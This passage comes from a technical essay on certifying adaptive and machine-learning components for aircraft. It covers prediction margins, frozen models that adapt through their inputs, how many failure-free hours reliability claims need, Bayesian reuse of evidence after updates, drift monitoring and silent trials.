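The errors can still cluster. Suppose the air grows steadily calmer, so that all 3,600 predictions in six minutes fall within their margins. Each success raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.00005, so it climbs from 0.01 to 0.19 and the margins become much tighter. Then the aircraft flies into turbulence. Each error lowers $\alpha_t$ by only 0.00495, so 39 predictions in a row, spanning almost four seconds, can be wrong before the margin becomes infinite. Over the whole period, 39 of 3,639 predictions would be wrong, or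 1.07%, close to the 1% the designer asked for.

The infinite margin does not help a controller either, because no action is safe against an error of unlimited size. A safety filter that used these margins would have to switch to its backup whenever the margin became infinite. The long-run rate can help decide how often a system may give its operator false alarms, but it does not give the probability of an error in the next second, on which a limit per flight hour is based.

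### Frozen models that adapt through their inputs

A network can adapt without changing its weights if its input includes recent history. Yadav and colleagues' network, whose weights are fixed after training, receives the latest 16 values of 23 signals. They found that a linear classifier could tell from the network's internal features which of three payloads the drone was carrying, with 98% accuracy, so the network had in effect identified the payload.

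A transformer is a network that compares the items in a sequence with one another. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (Goel and Bartlett, 2023) shows how to construct one that imitates the Kalman filter for a given linear system, with an error that stays below a small fixed limit for all time. This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

In *Can Transformers Learn Optimal Filtering for Unknown Systems?*, Du, Balim and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on measurements from many different systems and tested it on new ones. On linear systems, it predicted as well as a Kalman filter that used the correct model, although the transformer had to infer each system's behaviour from the measurements. It also gave promising results on a simulated quadrotor with unknown parameters. But they identified two classes of problem on which the transformer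 did worse. Their guarantee covers average performance over systems like those in training, so for any one aircraft it is much weaker than the Kalman filter's error equation.

Such a model has advantages for certification over one that changes its weights. There is only one version to test, the computation per step is fixed, and a faulty reading stops affecting Yadav and colleagues' network after 16 steps. (Recurrent networks, including those in some neural-aided Kalman filters, carry an internal memory forward and have no such cut-off.) The standard test bounds for frozen models apply again, but each test case has to be a complete history. A history for that network contains 368 numbers, and histories from the same flight are not independent. The 15,000 test cases that gave a margin of one percentage point would therefore require far more flying than 15,000 separate readings.

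A control loop can also change while the network's weights are frozen. If the network infers from its inputs that the payload has changed and responds with stronger commands, the stability margins change just as they would if it had learned new weights.

EASA defines online learning by whether a model's parameters change. A transformer that infers an aircraft's new dynamics from its recent motion therefore counts as frozen, while a roll controller that updates one physical coefficient within a proven range arguably counts as learning. A manufacturer could stay within the guidance by having the model adapt through its inputs instead of its weights. It would still have to give EASA quantified bounds on how the model generalises, covering every motion history the aircraft might have.

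## Whether operating experience can replace proof

Nobody can prove in advance how most flexible learners will behave. A developer could let the system operate, count its failures and use the record in place of a proof. Whether this works depends on how many hours of operation a convincing record requires, and on whether those hours still count after the system changes.

### How many hours a claim needs

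Suppose a system fails at a constant but unknown rate of $\lambda$ per hour, and its failures are independent. The probability that it completes $n$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda n}$. If a rate is so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance, a clean record is good evidence against that rate. This gives the 3/n limit used earlier for tests of a frozen model:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

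Showing from operating experience that a system meets aviation's limit for catastrophic failures takes about three billion hours of operation without such a failure. If one occurs, the total required rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. For a system with a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ per ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

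Butler and Finelli also examined whether debugging could reduce the testing time needed. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and the last of those bugs would take an average of 340,000 years to appear. They add that a system whose failure probability changes over time would need even more testing, because testers would have to estimate the probability separately for each period. The failure probability of a system that learns in service is likely to change in this way.

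Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ failure-free hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is therefore only 50%. An observer with strong prior confidence can claim more, but most of the final confidence then comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini show that to conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to failure is a million hours, an observer essentially has to believe it before testing begins.

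The same reasoning limits trust in a development procedure. If the first $n$ versions from a procedure were all good, and the observer had no prior opinion of the procedure, the probability that the next version is also good is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 20 good versions, the next one still has a 1 in 22 chance of not being good. An authority that approves a retraining procedure would have trouble reaching even this level of confidence, because it would first have to establish that all 20 versions were good.

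Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) explain in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that civil aviation avoids the problem by not requiring a statistical demonstration for design faults. It relies on development assurance instead. In a retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) paraphrase this policy as using "some other, insufficient method of certification". They acknowledge that defenders of the policy use the same arithmetic to argue that it makes little sense to demand a demonstration nobody can provide. That defence is weaker for a neural network because nobody can trace its weights to requirements.

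### What an update does to the count

The table shows the best bound that a failure-free record can support for a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 250 hours a month.

| Evidence that counts | Failure-free hours | 95% upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One aircraft, one month | 250 | $1.2 \times 10^{-2}$ |
| Whole fleet, one month | 250,000 | $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Whole fleet, one year | 3 million | $1.0 \times 10^{-6}$ |
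| Whole fleet, 30 years | 90 million | $3.3 \times 10^{-8}$ |

If the manufacturer updates the model every month and evidence must be collected from zero after each update, the second row is the most the fleet can reach. The bound in that row is slightly above the limit of $10^{-5}$ for a major failure, and it becomes available only on the day the fleet stops using that version. If every aircraft learns separately, the first row applies, provided that each aircraft's model stays the same for a month.

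An online learner can reasonably be described as a single program with a fixed update rule, but that is not enough to justify counting all its hours together, because the 3/n rule also needs a constant failure rate. A clean record covers only the states the learner has already been in. The adaptive controller with a steady disturbance, described earlier, appeared to improve for a quarter of an hour and then went unstable. Any number of clean ten-minute flights would have supported a low failure rate without revealing the instability.

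### Carrying evidence across a change

The industrial standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, so even a small change rules out all earlier evidence, which seems wasteful. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, call this too strict, because a small change rarely makes a system much worse. However, it is hard to decide how much the old evidence is still worth.

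Their method is conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires an assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can justify. The conservative version requires only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the rate is no more than $\epsilon$". It then finds, among all the prior distributions that fit the statement, the one that gives the lowest final confidence.

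Suppose the required bound is $p$, the developer aimed for a better rate $\epsilon$, and the assessor has prior confidence $\theta$ that the developer achieved it. In the worst case, the true rate is exactly $\epsilon$ if the developer succeeded and just above $p$ if not. After $n$ clean hours, the confidence that the rate is within the bound is then

$$C = \frac{\theta e^{-\epsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\epsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}.$$

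For $p = 10^{-5}$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, an assessor with $\theta = 0.5$ needs about 327,000 clean hours to reach 95% confidence, and one with $\theta = 0.9$ needs about 83,000. Bishop and colleagues quote a similar reduction for self-driving cars. Showing that the cars match the average American driver's rate of about one death per hundred million miles takes 275 million clean miles by the classical rule, but 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than that.

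*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) extends the method to a new version of a system. The extension relies on "unconditional improvement", the assumption that the new version is at least as safe as the old one with probability $\phi$, whatever the old version's true failure rate was. If the old version has a very long clean record, the formula above applies with $\phi$ in place of $\theta$.

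In the fleet example, an assessor with 50% prior confidence in the new version alone would need 39 days of fleet flying to reach 95%, but a monthly update would replace that version before then. With $\phi = 0.9$ and a long record for the old version, ten days would be enough. On the day of the update, however, the guaranteed confidence is only 90%, because even many years of safe flying by the old version cannot raise it above $\phi$, the assessor's confidence in the change itself.

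Unconditional improvement is plausible when engineers add an independent safety monitor to an unchanged system, since the new system should then fail only where the old one also failed. It is much harder to justify for retraining, which can change a network's response to any input. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a change meant to improve performance may not improve safety.

A safer learner can make the whole system less safe. Suppose the old learner on an aircraft issued 100 dangerous commands per million hours and a guard missed one of them. The retrained learner issues only 20, but they are unusual ones that the guard's designers did not foresee, and the guard misses five. The aircraft now carries out five times as many dangerous commands as before.

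A weaker assumption is that versions made by the new method are usually at least as safe as those made by the old one. Under this assumption, a longer failure-free record for the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. In one example, confidence started to fall once the old version had handled 500 million demands without failure. Such a record suggests that the old version was exceptionally good, so the new one could easily be worse and still be consistent with the assumption. The analysis has to allow for the worst case, in which the new version is not good enough.

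*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to changes in a system's surroundings. Its example is a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions with the same software. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter evidence adds less and less. The paper leaves combined changes in surroundings and software to future work.

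A prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another, as Salako and Muhammad (2025) stress in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The basic method also assumes that failures are independent. If conditions change so slowly that each block of ten successive hours succeeds or fails together, three billion hours provide only as much evidence as 300 million independent hours. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, make a claim dangerously optimistic.

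### Claims about the near future

An authority can let a fleet begin operating before it is confident about the fleet's whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests that about 1,000 flight tests, together with confidence from the development process, could support operating a small fleet for its first six months. Experience from those months then supports the next six.

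Bishop and colleagues calculate that if an assessor is 92% confident that a system has no dangerous design fault, then after any period of failure-free operation the assessor can be at least 95% confident that five times as much further operation will also be failure-free. Two months of failure-free operation would support that confidence for the next ten months if the fleet stays the same size, but only for about the next three if the fleet has grown from zero at a steady rate and continues to do so.

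If a manufacturer replaces a model every month, five clean days could make an assessor 95% confident in the remaining 25. But each new version again has an 8% chance of containing a dangerous fault. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 12 versions in a year are free of such faults is only 37%. Bishop and colleagues also do not expect anyone to be substantially confident that self-driving cars on public roads are completely free of faults.

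### Monitoring for drift

A developer who cannot show that the failure rate is low may still be able to notice when conditions change. Suppose a monitor calculates a score from each input, and that in normal conditions the scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Drift would raise the mean by $\delta$. The monitor keeps a number $W$ that starts at 1, and after each score $x$ it multiplies $W$ by

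$$e^{\delta x - \delta^2/2}.$$

If nothing changes, this factor averages 1, so the probability that $W$ ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. Statisticians compare $W$ to the wealth of a gambler who bets that conditions have changed, at odds that are fair if they have not.

After drift begins, $\ln W$ rises by an average of $\delta^2/2$ per reading. With $\delta = 0.5$, the monitor raises the alarm after about 37 readings if the drift was present from the start. In normal conditions, however, $\ln W$ falls at the same average rate. If the drift begins after 4,000 normal readings, $W$ takes about 4,000 more readings just to return to 1.

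*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) reports a smaller increase in detection delay for a more sophisticated test, whose median delay grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal samples. Some other tests have a different weakness. They rank each new score among all the earlier ones, so scores from after the shift gradually join the comparison group and start to look normal.

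The usual remedy, the CUSUM test, resets $W$ to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With this reset, a false alarm is certain sooner or later, and the designer can only choose how rare false alarms are. If the alarm sounds at $W = A$, false alarms are on average at least $A$ readings apart, and the delay in detecting a real change is about $\ln A/(\delta^2/2)$ readings.

| Average gap between false alarms, at least | Delay for a shift of 0.5 | Delay for a shift of 0.25 |
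|---|---|---|
| 1,000 readings | 55 readings | 221 readings |
| 1,000,000 readings | 111 readings | 442 readings |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer only doubles the detection delay, whereas halving the size of the shift quadruples it. Slow drift is therefore hard to detect, as it was with innovation tests on a Kalman filter. The figures assume that readings are independent and that the designer knows the size of the shift.

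A harmful change may leave the inputs looking normal, and even a shift that is detected may be harmless. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model, so they reproduce the shift on older data with known answers and measure the model's performance there. This requires knowing whether the population has changed or a fault in the data pipeline has corrupted the inputs. On real datasets with simulated faults, separating the two causes generally improved their performance estimates. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents a monitor that provably resists false alarms from shifts that do not worsen the model's performance.

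Monitoring errors is more direct, but it requires knowing the correct outputs. With an alarm threshold set at a likelihood ratio of a million, a CUSUM test needs about 3,500 checked cases to detect a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2%. By then the model has made about 70 errors. If the correct outputs arrive a month late, the alarm is also delayed by a month, and for many airborne functions the correct outputs never become available. A monitor that counts accidents cannot help prevent the first one.

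Recent sequential tests control false alarms while they track a model's risk. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) also proves limits on the detection time under some conditions. How quickly an increase in risk shows up also depends on which measure is tracked. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) considers a model's average risk since monitoring began. If the error rate doubles from 1% to 2% after 10,000 cases, that average takes another 10,000 cases to reach 1.5%.

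Asaadi and colleagues cannot observe the true position of the camera-steered unmanned aircraft in service, so their monitor estimates the probability that it is within two metres of the runway centreline. The monitor combines the image, the network's own estimates and a check for unusual images. They tuned it in a flight simulator, where the true position is available, so the accuracy of its probabilities in service depends on how realistic the simulator is.

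### Lower targets, simulation and silent trials

Less critical functions need much less operating evidence. A limit of $10^{-3}$ per hour, which applies to minor failures, requires 3,000 failure-free hours, which 12 aircraft can fly in a month. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s allowed no claim better than $10^{-4}$ per demand for safety-critical software, and supporting that claim takes about 30,000 failure-free demands. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the whole plant or aircraft so that no single program needs an extremely low failure rate. Operating evidence can therefore support a learner that only gives advice, even if the manufacturer updates it fairly often.

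Simulation can supply many more test hours. In their retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but say that doubt then shifts to the test equipment and the program that judges the results. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a condition that makes the learner fail, no number of simulated hours can raise confidence in the learner's safety above 99%.

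Testers can also make test conditions harder than those in service. Suppose a system fails once in a million ordinary hours and once in 10,000 hours of icing, and icing makes up 1% of service but half of the tests. The system will fail about 25 times as often in testing as in service, so an upper bound on its failure rate from the tests is safe to use in service. Salako and colleagues warn that this argument does not hold if engineers have misjudged which conditions are hard. Retraining a network might change which conditions are hard for it.

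In a trial without authority, the learner runs on the real aircraft with real inputs, but its outputs only go into a log. The pilot or an approved system stays in control, so the learner's mistakes harm nobody. A month of this on the whole fleet could support the bound of $1.2 \times 10^{-5}$ before an update controls anything. However, it also adds a month between collecting data and releasing the update. In the earlier drift example, where approval took eight months, the manufacturer would then have to release updates every three months instead of every four.

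The trial works best for alarms and predictions, because the log later shows whether they were right. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) explains why the record is harder to interpret when a system has authority to act. As with the sepsis model's alarms, when a monitor brakes and the outcome is safe, the record does not show whether braking was necessary, and any reconstruction of what would have happened otherwise depends on a model. The paper also finds that logs that record failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use the logs cautiously.

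When a learning controller is tested in a silent trial, the aircraft responds to the pilot's commands, so the log does not record where the learner's commands would have taken it. A learner that adapts during the trial also learns only from flights the pilot controlled. Once it takes over, its own commands start to affect the data it learns from, and this is when the problems with the adaptive flight controllers occurred.

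### Proofs also need experience

Proof does not remove the need for operating evidence. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the product and its environment, not to the product in the real world. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

The proof for the learning safety filter described earlier assumes that no disturbance exceeds 0.1. Suppose three million flight hours pass without a larger one. By the 3/n rule, larger disturbances could still occur up to once in a million hours. If any of them might cause a catastrophe, the proof supports a failure rate of $10^{-6}$ per hour, not $10^{-9}$. Engineers would need the same three billion hours as before to reach $10^{-9}$ from pass-or-fail records alone.

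Engineers have better evidence than that, though. They can measure gusts, so they can see how close the largest ones came to the limit and estimate how rare larger ones are. Gusts also do not depend on the software version, so the record stays valid after an update, and measurements from other aircraft can extend it. But if a learner changes where or how the aircraft flies, for example by passing closer to obstacles, the aircraft may meet disturbances that the old record does not cover.
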